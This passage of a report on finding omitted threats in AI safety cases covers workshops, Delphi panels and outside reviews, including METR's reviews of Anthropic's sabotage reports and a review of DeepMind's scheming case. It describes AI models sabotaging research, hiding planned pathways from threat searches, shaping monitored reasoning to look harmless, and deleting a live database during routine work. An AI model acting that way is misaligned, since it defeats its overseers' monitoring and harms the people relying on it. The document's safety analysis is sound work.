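Much of what surrounds a model does have a design, so the difference is smaller than it first appears. Northmere chose which tools Alder can use, which requests the filters block, who sees the alarms and how updates reach customers. A team can diagram all this and examine it with guide words or STPA. But there is no design to diagram for what customers and criminals might do with a capable model. What-if questions and pre-mortems suit that part better, though they depend more on imagination.

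Another difference is that an attacker can look for the worst moment and trigger two failures together, whereas a valve sticks at a bad moment only by chance. HAZOP teams usually study one deviation at a time, so they could miss an attack that needs three harmless-looking steps. Mylius's example covers such attacks better because its scenarios include an agent that plans around the safeguards.

Plants also change more slowly than AI systems. Rushton and colleagues found that companies struggled to decide which modifications needed a new HAZOP, and saw little evidence that small changes carry small risks. If Northmere lets Alder send payments, the change might take an engineer one afternoon, but it opens pathways that the team had no reason to consider in last month's workshop. The workshop's results should therefore describe the exact system the team examined, and Northmere should repeat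 the relevant part of the workshop when it adds a tool.

Even with good drawings and a stable plant, the chemical industry can't be sure of finding every hazard. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) calls hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and concludes that established methods such as HAZOP do not guarantee completeness. An AI developer has less to work with and should expect to miss more.

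### A workshop for Alder

On this evidence, Northmere should combine the methods and do the solitary work first:

1. **Write alone.** Participants receive a description of Alder, its tools and its customers, but not the existing threat list. They spend half an hour on a pre-mortem in which Alder has caused at least 100 deaths.
2. **Pool the answers.** The leader merges duplicates and records who suggested what. Northmere can then see how far the lists overlap, bearing in mind that capture-recapture estimates are usually too low.
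3. **Work through the diagram.** Two small teams do this separately, one with guide words and one with STPA, since the ammonia teams found different things. Both include updates, outages and the switch to a backup system, which are Alder's nearest equivalents to start-up and shutdown.
4. **Compare.** Only now do the teams see the existing list. They count the threats it lacks and check the reasons for every threat that somebody wants to drop.

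Turner's survey of senior safety engineers confirmed the common belief that workshops speed up as they go along. The team may have learned how to work together, or it may be tired and copying earlier answers. Northmere can guard against fatigue and copying by limiting the length of each day and having the two teams start at different ends of the diagram.

A workshop should also record every question, including those that produced no findings. Only a minority of the companies in Rushton and colleagues' survey did so, and at least one recorded only the items that required action. A reviewer can't tell from such a record whether the team rejected a threat or never considered it.

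Who takes part in a workshop may matter more than which method it uses. In the running example, 88 threat lists had passed the earlier checks, and 18 of them (20%) still had a material omission. Suppose workshops with fresh participants found omissions in seven of those 18 lists. Then 81 lists would pass, and 11 of them (14%) would still be incomplete. If the people who wrote each list also ran its workshop, they might find omissions in only two, and 19% of the lists that passed would be incomplete. These detection rates are guesses, but people who didn't think of a threat when they wrote the list may well miss it again a month later.

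### Language models as participants

Engineers were trying to automate HAZOP long before language models became useful. Taylor (2017) revisits this history in *Automated HAZOP revisited*. Cameron and colleagues (2017) did not think attempts to automate part of the work had been fully satisfactory.

Mylius thinks language models would do better with structured methods. "Think of everything that could go wrong" is vague, whereas "give five reasons why the blue team might delay a shutdown" is a small task whose answer a person can check. STPA breaks the analysis into hundreds of such tasks and records how each answer connects to a loss. Mylius also cites a 2025 review by Graydon and Lehman, who recommend treating the use of language models to write safety arguments as experimental until research shows that it works. Mylius expects newer reasoning models to be more reliable, but he reports no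 trial.

A language model has some clear advantages as a participant. Its answers aren't affected by boredom late in a long workshop or by fear of contradicting the boss, and it can answer while others are talking. It can also produce a long list of scenarios quickly, but people then have to review them. If a model suggests 500 scenarios and a person needs two minutes to judge each one, the review takes almost 17 hours.

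The more serious weakness is that a language model may miss the same threats as Northmere's staff. It was probably trained on the same reports and catalogues they have read, so it may confidently suggest what everyone already knows. Running it ten times does not produce ten independent searches. Northmere should therefore let people write their own lists before they see the model's, and give more weight to suggestions that depend on details of Alder's design.

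It should be especially wary of using Alder to look for threats from Alder. One listed threat is that the model acts against its operators, and a model that intended to do this could leave out the pathway it planned to use. Using another company's model reduces that danger, although that model may have been trained on much of the same text.

No workshop on a frontier AI system in 2025 or 2026 seems to have published a count of the threats it added to an existing list, with or without help from a language model. Mylius proposes a pilot that would produce such a count. A company would apply STPA to a threat it already worries about, compare the results with its current analysis, and record how many new scenarios it found, how severe they were and how much staff time it took to find them. The company could also test a language model by giving only one of two teams access to it, then asking judges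 to decide which scenarios are real without knowing which team produced them.

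## What does a Delphi panel add to a threat list?

A Delphi panel collects written answers from experts who never meet and don't know who said what. Unlike in a workshop, a senior participant can't sway the others, and the experts don't all have to be free on the same day. The panel can find missing threats if its organisers ask for them. But a panel that only rates an existing list doesn't test whether the list is complete, however many experts it has.

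### How the method works

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wanted the most reliable consensus they could get from a group of experts. They sent the experts a series of detailed questionnaires and gave them controlled feedback on the group's opinions between rounds.

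Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, lists three basic features. The organisers pass on opinions without names, they run several rounds with feedback after each, and they express the group's answer as a statistic, such as a median. A typical panel works like this:

1. Each expert answers the same questions alone and gives reasons.
2. The organisers summarise the answers and reasons, remove the names and send the summary to everyone.
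3. Each expert reads it and either keeps or changes her answer.
4. The organisers repeat the last two steps until they reach their stopping rule.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a Delphi panel with four questionnaires. The organisers find the middle half of the answers and invite anyone outside it to defend or reconsider her view. Suppose a panel estimates the chance that a faulty update to Alder disables hospitals, and the middle half of its answers runs from 1% to 5%. The organisers would ask an expert who said 30% to explain her estimate, and the others might learn that she used to run a hospital's computer systems.

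Organisers can stop a Delphi panel after a fixed number of rounds, when the experts agree closely enough, or when their answers stop changing. Dalkey reports that opinions usually converge from round to round, so organisers who wait for agreement will often get it. When the panel is looking for missing threats, it is better to stop once a round produces almost no new threats.

A Delphi panel can converge and still be wrong. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He thought its apparent consensus owed more to group suggestion than to real agreement, but allowed that it might have some value as an informal way to prompt ideas. Searching for missing threats is closer to prompting ideas than to estimating probabilities. A reviewer can check a suggested threat on its merits, but often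 has only the panel's judgement to support a probability.

### Asking for threats or rating them

Northmere could open its panel by asking, "How could Alder contribute to at least 100 deaths in the next twelve months?" Or it could show the experts its three original threats and ask them to rate each from 1 to 5. Only the open question tests the claim that the list is complete. Even five hundred experts could agree on their ratings of the three threats without mentioning one that the list omits, such as a threat involving hospitals.

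If Northmere also asks the panel to rate the threats it has dismissed, a high rating may expose a bad reason for dismissing one. It could also end the questionnaire by asking what the list leaves out. That is better than not asking, but panellists who have just spent an hour rating cyberattacks and biological weapons may find it hard to think of other threats.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a Delphi study, began with four open questions to experts in economics, technological forecasting and AI forecasting, who could answer at any length. The aim was to collect research questions and methods for forecasting AI, so the study shows that a panel can build a list from scratch, but not how well it would find dangers.

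A developer that runs an open panel should report how many of the suggested threats were new and how many of those reached the final round. Nobody seems to have published these numbers for a frontier AI threat list.

### The panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that used a fixed list. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on which AI risks are most severe, who is most vulnerable to them and who should deal with them. The rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) completed all three.

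The list was the AI Risk Repository's 24 subdomains. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they take "pragmatic", cost-effective ones. They also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 industries are, and how much responsibility each kind of actor bears.

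Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's ratings, anonymous comments and an AI-written summary of those comments. The survey form was pre-filled with each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but may also have encouraged experts to keep them.

For vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues declared a consensus if at least 90% of ratings were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. (Their supplement gives the second figure as more than 50%.) They did not apply this rule to severity, for which the results are averages. The experts disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were.

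On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new measures. With pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 had at least a 5% chance.

In these figures, an outcome counts as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harms such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing. A 20% chance of catastrophe therefore does not mean a 20% chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the averages summarise what the experts believe and are not calibrated forecasts.

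The choice of experts may have raised the estimates too. Some nominated themselves through a public form, and people who worry about AI may be more eager to take part. Of the 826 people the team invited through channels it could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, although some used a far stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths.

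The panel was also geographically narrow. Of the experts who gave a region, 79% were from North America or Europe, and only two people were from Africa. Such a group could easily have no experience of a threat that is obvious to someone who runs a clinic in Lagos.

### What the ratings can do for Northmere

The ratings are most useful for challenging the reasons in Northmere's crosswalk. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity and what Northmere decided about each.

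| Risk | Experts with relevant knowledge | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With pragmatic measures | Northmere's crosswalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% | Covered |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% | Excluded |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 84 | 21.0% | 12% | Covered |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% | Excluded |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% | Missing, so added |

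Northmere excluded power centralisation, arguing that it is an effect of the whole industry and that Alder barely changes it. The panel's 18% does not refute this, since the experts rated all the world's AI over five years rather than one product over twelve months. But they also gave developers of general-purpose AI high or primary responsibility for nearly every risk. A reviewer could fairly ask Northmere to estimate its share, because if every developer calls its own share negligible, no safety case will deal with the total.

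A low rating is a poor reason to drop a threat. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th of the 24 risks for severity, but eighth when all 272 experts chose the three risks that worried them most. It may be among the most important threats for Northmere, which sells to ambulance dispatchers.

The categories are also too coarse for a threat list, as the crosswalk showed. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, but kept the broad categories because finer ones would have overburdened the experts. Each risk already required about 30 judgements, counting both severity scenarios and all the actors and industries, so a list of 200 pathways would require about 6,000.

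### Why 272 experts don't confirm the list

Saeri and colleagues describe no question that asked the 272 experts what the list of 24 categories left out, so the study does not show that the experts endorsed the list. The supplement says the researchers chose the taxonomy partly because its designers meant it to be "collectively exhaustive", and they needed to be confident that it represented all the risks. They therefore assumed from the start that the list was complete, though they concede elsewhere that some catastrophic scenarios don't fit neatly into the categories.

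Slattery, Saeri and Thompson helped create the repository and then served on the core team for the Delphi panel. The Delphi paper's co-authors, many of whom served as panellists, include Chin, Gipiškis and Mylius, whose work on AI hazards came up in earlier sections. Their expertise is a good reason to invite them, but they are unlikely to notice a threat that their own work overlooks. A safety case that cites the repository and the panel as two separate checks on completeness is relying on the same list for both.

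The supplement includes three to five comments on each risk. None clearly proposes a 25th risk, but one expert asked for another type of actor, people subject to AI decisions, such as someone refused a loan. The study's "affected stakeholder" category seems to include them already, but the expert evidently didn't read it that way.

The lack of new risks in these comments is weak evidence that the experts raised none. Saeri and colleagues preferred comments that reflected a pattern across several experts, so they could have left out a threat that only one expert mentioned.

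The comments are more useful for finding pathways. One expert describes an AI agent that deletes part of a company's live database while doing an ordinary job, and imagines the same thing happening to airline passenger records. This example resembles Alder's break-in at another company, the threat that Northmere's crosswalk missed. The comment would have shown Northmere that subdomain 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals", can include harm done during legitimate work.

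The same expert imagines an AI system that runs laboratory experiments and accidentally creates a dangerous virus while trying to solve a human problem. Northmere's entry on biological threats covers only misuse, so it would miss this kind of accident. Another comment describes a bank whose fraud detection fails because the model or the computing service behind it has got worse. A similar failure in a hospital would be close to the faulty update.

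Panel members described these pathways because they were asked to explain their ratings, although the panel wasn't intended to find pathways. Saeri and colleagues say that all the study's data is public, so a developer can read beyond the published excerpts.

### How a consensus rule deletes a rare threat

Suppose Northmere runs an open panel of 30 people, who suggest 60 different threats and then rate each from 1 (unimportant) to 5 (critical). One panellist, who works for a water company, knows that some treatment plants' software accepts repeated commands without asking for confirmation. If Alder keeps retrying a command that appears to have failed, it could put a dangerous amount of a chemical into the water supply.

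She and two others who know such plants rate the threat 5. The other 27 have never seen the software and rate it 1. The median is 1, and 90% of the ratings equal it. Under the rule Saeri and colleagues used, this would count as a consensus that the threat is unimportant. If a fourth person had rated it 5, there would be no consensus, but the threat would still fail any test that required a high median.

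Saeri and colleagues used their rule only to describe agreement and kept all 24 risks. An organiser who used such a rule to shorten a list would discard the suggestions Northmere most needs, because a threat that most panellists recognise is probably in a catalogue already.

A threat can be lost before the panel votes if the organiser merges it into a broader category. Merging the water company's example into "attacks on critical infrastructure", for instance, removes the pathway and turns an accident into an attack. An AI-written summary can introduce the same errors. Saeri and colleagues reduced this risk by giving experts the individual comments along with the summary.

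Feedback may also discourage dissent. Under Helmer-Hirschberg's procedure, only the experts with unusual answers have to explain them. That gives a lone expert a chance to persuade the others, but it also gives her more work, and she may agree or drop out to avoid it. But one of the 272 experts, who rated every kind of actor at least highly vulnerable to false information, kept to this view while acknowledging that it might not be the consensus.

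The simplest protection is a rule that no vote can remove a threat. It leaves the list only if somebody explains in writing why it can't cause severe harm and its proposer has had a chance to reply. The organiser keeps the original wording under every merged entry. Northmere then uses the ratings to decide what to investigate first. It also helps to let people answer "don't know", or to have them rate only what they know about, as Saeri and colleagues did. If only the three people who know water plants had rated the retried command, it would have scored 5.

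Another option is a "policy Delphi", which *Forecasting AI Progress* describes as a way to generate opposing views on a topic. The organisers want a clear account of the panel's disagreement, so they have no reason to push the panel towards a single answer.

Keeping minority threats creates more work, because somebody has to read them all and many will be far-fetched or too vague to investigate. But the organiser can also use them to estimate how complete the search is. Suppose the panel makes 90 suggestions in total, and 18 threats appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate puts the chance that the next suggestion is new at 18/90, or 20%. If the organiser deletes those 18 threats as outliers, the estimate falls to zero and the search wrongly appears complete.

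### A panel for Alder

Northmere should choose some people who know the places where customers use Alder, as well as people who know AI. Saeri and colleagues required their experts to have at least two years in a relevant AI role or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Those criteria suited their questions, but they would exclude most hospital IT managers, who know far more than AI specialists do about what happens when an update fails at night.

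In the first round, the panellists would receive a description of Alder and its customers, but no threat list, and would write down every route to severe harm they could think of. In the second, they would see the group's suggestions beside Northmere's own list, including the threats Northmere dismissed and its reasons. They would look for gaps and challenge those reasons. In the third, they would submit ratings and replies, and could still add new threats.

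A panel can include people from many countries who could not all attend the same workshop. It is less suited to details of Alder's design, which Northmere may not want to send to dozens of outsiders. It is also slow. The 272-expert study took three months, and Northmere might give Alder new tools before a panel of that length finished.

In the running example, 81 threat lists had passed the earlier checks, and 11 of them (14%) still had a material omission. If an open panel found omissions in three of those 11 lists, 78 lists would pass, and eight of them (10%) would still be incomplete. A panel that only rated the 24 subdomains might expose one omission, if a high rating led a developer to reconsider a threat it had dismissed. Then 80 lists would pass, and ten of them (12.5%) would still be incomplete. These detection rates are guesses too.

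### Panels without people

In 2025, Barrett and colleagues described a Delphi panel in which language models take the place of all the experts, and used it to estimate probabilities for doubts about a cyber safety case. They hoped to make such estimates easier to reproduce and inspect, because outsiders often can't tell how a developer's staff arrived at a number.

The model is long out of date, but a newer one would not fix the main problem with using such a panel to check completeness. Barrett and colleagues tested whether the panel could put probabilities on questions it was given, not whether it could identify a missing threat. Fifty instances of one model also lack the independence of 50 experts, because they all learned from the same text. Telling an instance to act as a water engineer may change which facts it mentions, but doesn't give it experience of a particular plant.

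Copies that repeat one another would also make the search look complete before it is, as with the two teams that had copied from the same report. Reproducibility doesn't help here, because a panel that gives the same answers every time leaves out the same threats every time.

Other simulated panels come closer to generating a list. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) used open-ended questions to draw out as many new ideas as possible. One AI agent collected the answers, wrote the next questions and decided when the panel had reached consensus. The study covered the future of generative AI, not threats from a particular system. Such an agent could also drop rare ideas unnoticed, since it both rewords the answers and decides when to stop.

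Later research has still mostly been about estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses language models for structured risk estimation. It cites a 2024 study in which simulated panels' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's but had a positive bias. It also cites 2025 work on AI-assisted identification of risks in nuclear reactors, which is closer to finding missing threats.

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) examines whether language models forecast better after deliberating, as teams of human experts have done. It describes the evidence on models' forecasting as mixed, since some studies found them close to human performance or better, while human experts clearly beat them in a public tournament. Models may have improved since then, but better forecasts would not show that they can complete a threat list. Researchers can score a forecast once the outcome is known,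 but they can't count a threat the panel missed until it causes harm or somebody else finds it.

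## What do independent reviewers find when they look for omitted threats?

An independent reviewer reads a developer's finished argument and looks for reasons to reject it. She can find missing threats this way, but whether she does depends largely on what the developer asks her to do and what she reads first.

### Three rounds of challenge

A company that writes a safety case for its own model wants the model to turn out safe. Barrett and colleagues, who put numbers on the cyber template from the first section, expect this to distort the work. For instance, the team might test for a dangerous skill with tasks on which the model is unlikely to show it. They propose that the developer argue for safety as strongly as it can, rather than try harder to be impartial, and that other people look for faults. A court works in a similar way, hearing both a defence lawyer and a prosecutor.

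They suggest forming a team with varied backgrounds, then challenging its work in three stages:

1. **Team members** regularly attack their own argument, with help from pre-mortems, checklists and language models.
2. **Internal challengers**, who work for the company but did not help to build the safety case, look for further faults.
3. **Outsiders**, such as testing organisations, government agencies or independent researchers, do the same.

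At each stage the challengers record their doubts as defeaters, and the developer changes the case to answer them or records those it can't answer as residual doubts. Until somebody resolves a defeater, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. Suppose a reviewer attaches the note "nothing here about faulty updates" to Northmere's completeness claim. Northmere then can't claim that Alder's deployment poses no unacceptable risk until it has dealt with the note.

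Barrett and colleagues also provide a checklist for cyber cases. Under "completeness uncertainty" it asks whether the developer has considered:

- how the AI system interacts with the infrastructure around it;
- unintended consequences of optimising the system, or of behaviour that emerges unexpectedly;
- whether the assumptions in its separate safety cases are compatible.

Other questions on the checklist are also relevant to omitted threats. One is about different kinds of attackers, including insiders and persistent people with little skill. Another is whether the team has looked beyond the threats that come to mind first, with the example of a team that includes at least one threat "that nobody is talking about in the literature".

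The question about infrastructure might have led Northmere to consider the hospitals. But a busy team can answer "yes, we considered that" to every question on the list. It would be harder to answer without thinking if the team had to name the threats it considered and explain what it decided about them.

The reviewer's instructions matter too. She can do a good job of confirming that the evidence supports each claim without considering any threat the safety case omits, but if Northmere asks her to find what is missing, she has to look outside the document. Barrett and colleagues mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved partly credited the reviewers' mindset, because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. This is one person's explanation of one success, so it shows that the approach can work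 but not how often.

Barrett and colleagues think that the opposite biases of developers and challengers will largely cancel out. That is plausible when both sides are arguing about the same claim, but challengers can't raise a threat that neither side has thought of.

### What a list hides from its readers

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978) used one for a car that won't start. One version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases in which a car wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged under each branch.

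Other participants did the same with a tree from which the experimenters had removed three branches. Cars still failed for the missing reasons, so those failures now belonged under "all other problems". If someone with the full tree would put 40 cases under the three branches and five under "all other problems", she should put 45 under "all other problems" with the shorter tree.

People assigned far too few cases to "all other problems". They mostly divided the cases from the removed branches among the branches they could still see, as if the fault tree were nearly complete. Both students and garage mechanics did this. The mechanics' estimate for "all other problems" rose by only about half as much as it should have, although they presumably knew about omitted causes such as starter faults.

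Later research supports the finding that expertise helps but isn't enough. In an experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, but they still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared three explanations for this: the missing causes don't come to mind, people aren't sure which branch a cause belongs to, or they trust the tree to be complete. They concluded that failing to think of missing causes is a widespread problem in such estimates, and that unclear categories can make it worse.

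These participants were estimating proportions and had not been asked to search for missing branches. A reviewer who knows she is looking for gaps should do better. But she usually starts by reading the developer's list, and the experiments suggest that this will make whatever the list omits seem smaller. She may then overlook the same threats without having decided that they should be left out.

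A more detailed list could even make this worse. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people considered a branch more important when they saw it as two branches. If Northmere divided "cyber misuse" into six entries, a reviewer might conclude that most of the danger from Alder was cyber misuse.

### A blind first pass

The remedy, as for Northmere's workshop and Delphi panel, is for reviewers to write their own threat lists alone before they see Northmere's. They then combine their lists and give Northmere a dated copy before it hands over its own list and its reasons for leaving threats out. The reviewers record each unexplained difference as a defeater before they read the rest of the case and examine its evidence.

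The dated copy shows which threats the reviewers thought of on their own. If their list includes no threats missing from Northmere's, that is better evidence that Northmere's list is complete than a reviewer saying she read it and found nothing missing.

Northmere should supply original documents where it can. If its safety team writes a summary of Alder for the reviewers, the team will leave out details it thinks don't matter, such as the fact that every customer receives an update at the same moment. The reviewers would then miss the hospital threat for the same reason Northmere did.

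A blind pass takes extra time, and many of the threats it finds will already be on the developer's list. It also can't show that the developer wrongly dismissed a threat, because a reviewer has to read the developer's reason to check whether it is true.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led the official inquiry. *The Nimrod Review*, his 2009 report, concluded that fuel had probably come into contact with a very hot air duct.

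The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for it before the accident. The Ministry of Defence had hired QinetiQ as an independent adviser, and QinetiQ had supported the result.

The safety case listed the danger from fuel and hot ducts in that part of the aircraft, but it rated a fuel leak there as improbable, although the fleet had a history of leaks. In this report's terms, it was a wrongly dismissed threat. A crosswalk would have marked the entry as covered, and a blind first pass might have produced the same entry. The mistake was in the reason for treating the threat as tolerable, which a reviewer could have checked against maintenance records.

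Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had not properly read BAE Systems' reports before supporting them. Anyone who had read them would have noticed that about 40% of the hazards were still marked "open". He also found that people widely assumed the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and that this assumption had reduced the safety case to a paperwork exercise.

Feakins and colleagues call the general problem "paper safety", where people write a safety case to confirm what they already believe. An outside signature can make this worse, because the next reader will assume somebody has checked the case.

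### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

Some AI developers have begun to let outsiders examine their arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the risk of sabotage by the company's Claude models was very low but not negligible. It defined sabotage as a misaligned model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a separate one by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. These reviews come close to the second and third stages that Barrett and colleagues proposed.

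Anthropic listed nine pathways to sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models or influencing decisions inside a major government. Its argument therefore needed the completeness claim that if the risk from each of the nine is low, the overall risk of sabotage is low. METR agreed with this claim in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and rated both the reasoning and the information behind it sufficient. The review describes METR's questions, interviews and document checks, but no separate search for a tenth pathway.

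METR did find an omission in two of the pathways, both about sabotage of safety research. Anthropic had concentrated on how a model might interfere with particular experiments or code. METR noted that a model could also slow the work by influencing which research the team chose to do. METR classed this as a minor issue, and the issue remained in METR's final review.

Perhaps the most valuable finding came from asking for details, and no reviewer could have discovered it from the published text. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including several about whether training had pressured the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. This mattered because Anthropic's staff and software checked that reasoning for signs of trouble. Anthropic first replied that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated, found that the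 pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

The review took about ten weeks. As Anthropic revised its drafts, the number of significant issues fell from six in an earlier version of METR's review to three in the final version, and the number of minor issues fell from 17 to nine.

The next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, listed eight pathways and no longer included "leaks that sabotage the AI developer". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again rated the step from the separate pathways to the overall conclusion as sufficient, and its list of disagreements about pathways does not mention the change. Both ratings could be right if leaks were never an important route to catastrophe. But METR gives no reason for accepting the shorter list, so a reader can't tell whether it considered the omission.

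METR did notice a different omission in the 2026 report, which no longer stated the assumption that no other major AI developer used Claude on a large scale. The 2025 report had stated this assumption, and the 2026 report still relied on it. If another developer did use Claude that widely, with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's, Claude might have better opportunities for sabotage there. METR called the omission significant, and Anthropic's revised version in March did not resolve it. A reviewer who had not read the 2025 report could easily have missed the omission, so Northmere should give its reviewers the old threat lists as soon as they finish the blind pass.

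METR also found a threat that Anthropic had "assumed away". Anthropic argued that its staff would probably notice if misaligned behaviour spread from one copy of the model to others. METR accepted this for copies inside the company, but objected that the behaviour could spread among customers' copies first and then reach Anthropic. Anthropic's report had omitted this pathway because it limited its overall assessment to internal use. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report.

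### A pathway missing from the automated research argument

Anthropic's separate Risk Report of February 2026 covered several threats, including the possibility that AI might automate research and development, which could speed up progress in dangerous fields. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

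METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies the section's most important omission as a route to harm that doesn't require full automation. Suppose AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people still chose the research direction. Anthropic's test would not count this as full automation, but progress might become dramatically faster.

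This shows how a safety case can miss a pathway because of where it sets a threshold. Anthropic had listed the threat and asked its employees a reasonable question, but the question was about the end of a process that could become dangerous much earlier. Northmere would make the same mistake if it asked only whether Alder could run an entire cyberattack unaided.

METR also objected to using AI research as an early warning for other fields, because Anthropic had given no explicit argument that dangerous biology or cyber research would be automated later than AI research. METR thought the claim was probably right but said it lacked the expertise to investigate it deeply.

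METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. It expected Anthropic to correct this and removed the issue from an updated version of its review, but kept the objection about partial automation. Adding a pathway to a safety case takes more work than correcting a count because it requires new evidence.

METR agreed with Anthropic's final conclusion in all three reviews. In the third, though, METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to support that conclusion and relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field.

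### A review from outside Google DeepMind

The reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case had far less access and worked mainly from published documents (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*). DeepMind clarified its top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work in total.

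DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, on the premise that a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness to do so. The reviewers looked for pathways to harm that didn't need both, and they used two real disasters to challenge the stealth requirement. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single change to an important system caused the damage without anyone having to hide anything.

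DeepMind could reply that these were accidents, whereas its safety case was about a model that deliberately and covertly pursues its own aims. That would be a fair answer to the criticism that the list omitted accidents, but a less convincing defence of the premise, because a misaligned model might also need to get only one harmful change past ordinary checks.

The review team also identified "precursor pathways", in which today's model weakens a company's safety systems and a later model exploits the weakness. The weakening might be unintentional, since staff could come to rely on the model too much. A developer that assesses each model separately could miss such a pathway, because neither model causes the disaster alone.

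DeepMind's safety framework covers misuse, misalignment and AI research, but the reviewers noted that it doesn't cover combinations of these, such as a criminal using a model that is also misaligned. The framework also omits risks from mistakes and from interactions among several AI systems, which DeepMind has recognised in other work.

The reviewers recommend that others do their own pathway analysis and then compare it with the developer's. Their own attempt was not fully blind, because every team member had read DeepMind's paper before they brainstormed pathways together. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, and applied the standards for a real deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used the document for one. Their favourable view of the review method deserves some caution, because one of its inventors, Robin Bloomfield, co-authored the review.

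| Review | Time | Access | Said to be missing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, sabotage, 2025 | About ten weeks | Unredacted report, written answers and interviews | A model's influence on the choice of safety research | Still in the final review |
| METR, sabotage, 2026 | Three weeks | Unredacted report and answers to over two dozen questions | An assumption about other developers; spread through customers' copies | Second issue settled, first still open |
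| METR, automated research, 2026 | About seven weeks | Unpublished supplement and earlier correspondence | Rapid progress before full automation | Still in the updated review |
| Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, scheming, 2026 | Three months | Published documents and little contact | Harm without stealth; combined threats | No revision reported |

Each review found omissions, which suggests that outside reviewers are worth having. Most of the omissions were pathways, assumptions or gaps between categories, which a crosswalk would probably have missed. But we can't tell from four reviews of two companies' documents how likely reviewers are to find an omission, because nobody knows how many they didn't find.

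### What decides a review's worth

Access helps reviewers check a developer's answers, but it may make their search for threats less independent. METR could question staff and see redacted passages, which is how it overturned Anthropic's answer about training. But it had also received a draft of the internal review soon after it started, so it could see what Anthropic's own challengers had noticed. The DeepMind reviewers had much less information, and they built their own pathways partly because they hadn't been given any pathways to start from. A developer can get both benefits by withholding its threat list and internal review at first, then giving reviewers access to its files.

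Reviewers need enough time to think about the system as well as read about it, and three weeks is not long for eight pathways and dozens of questions. They also need to start early. METR reviewed Opus 4.6 after its release and said it would have been less confident in its conclusion about sabotage without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. A reviewer who has to decide before release doesn't have that evidence.

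Different threats require different expertise, and one organisation is unlikely to have all of it. METR knows a great deal about AI agents, but it had to leave the comparison with biology and cyber research largely unexamined. A review team for Alder would have an obvious weakness if nobody on it had run hospital computers.

If Northmere pays its reviewer and can replace her next year, she has a reason not to criticise it too strongly. A regulator or an industry fund could choose and pay her instead. Even an unpaid reviewer may depend on the developer for permission to examine its next model. It would help to agree the fee and length of the appointment before the work begins, and to make neither depend on her findings.

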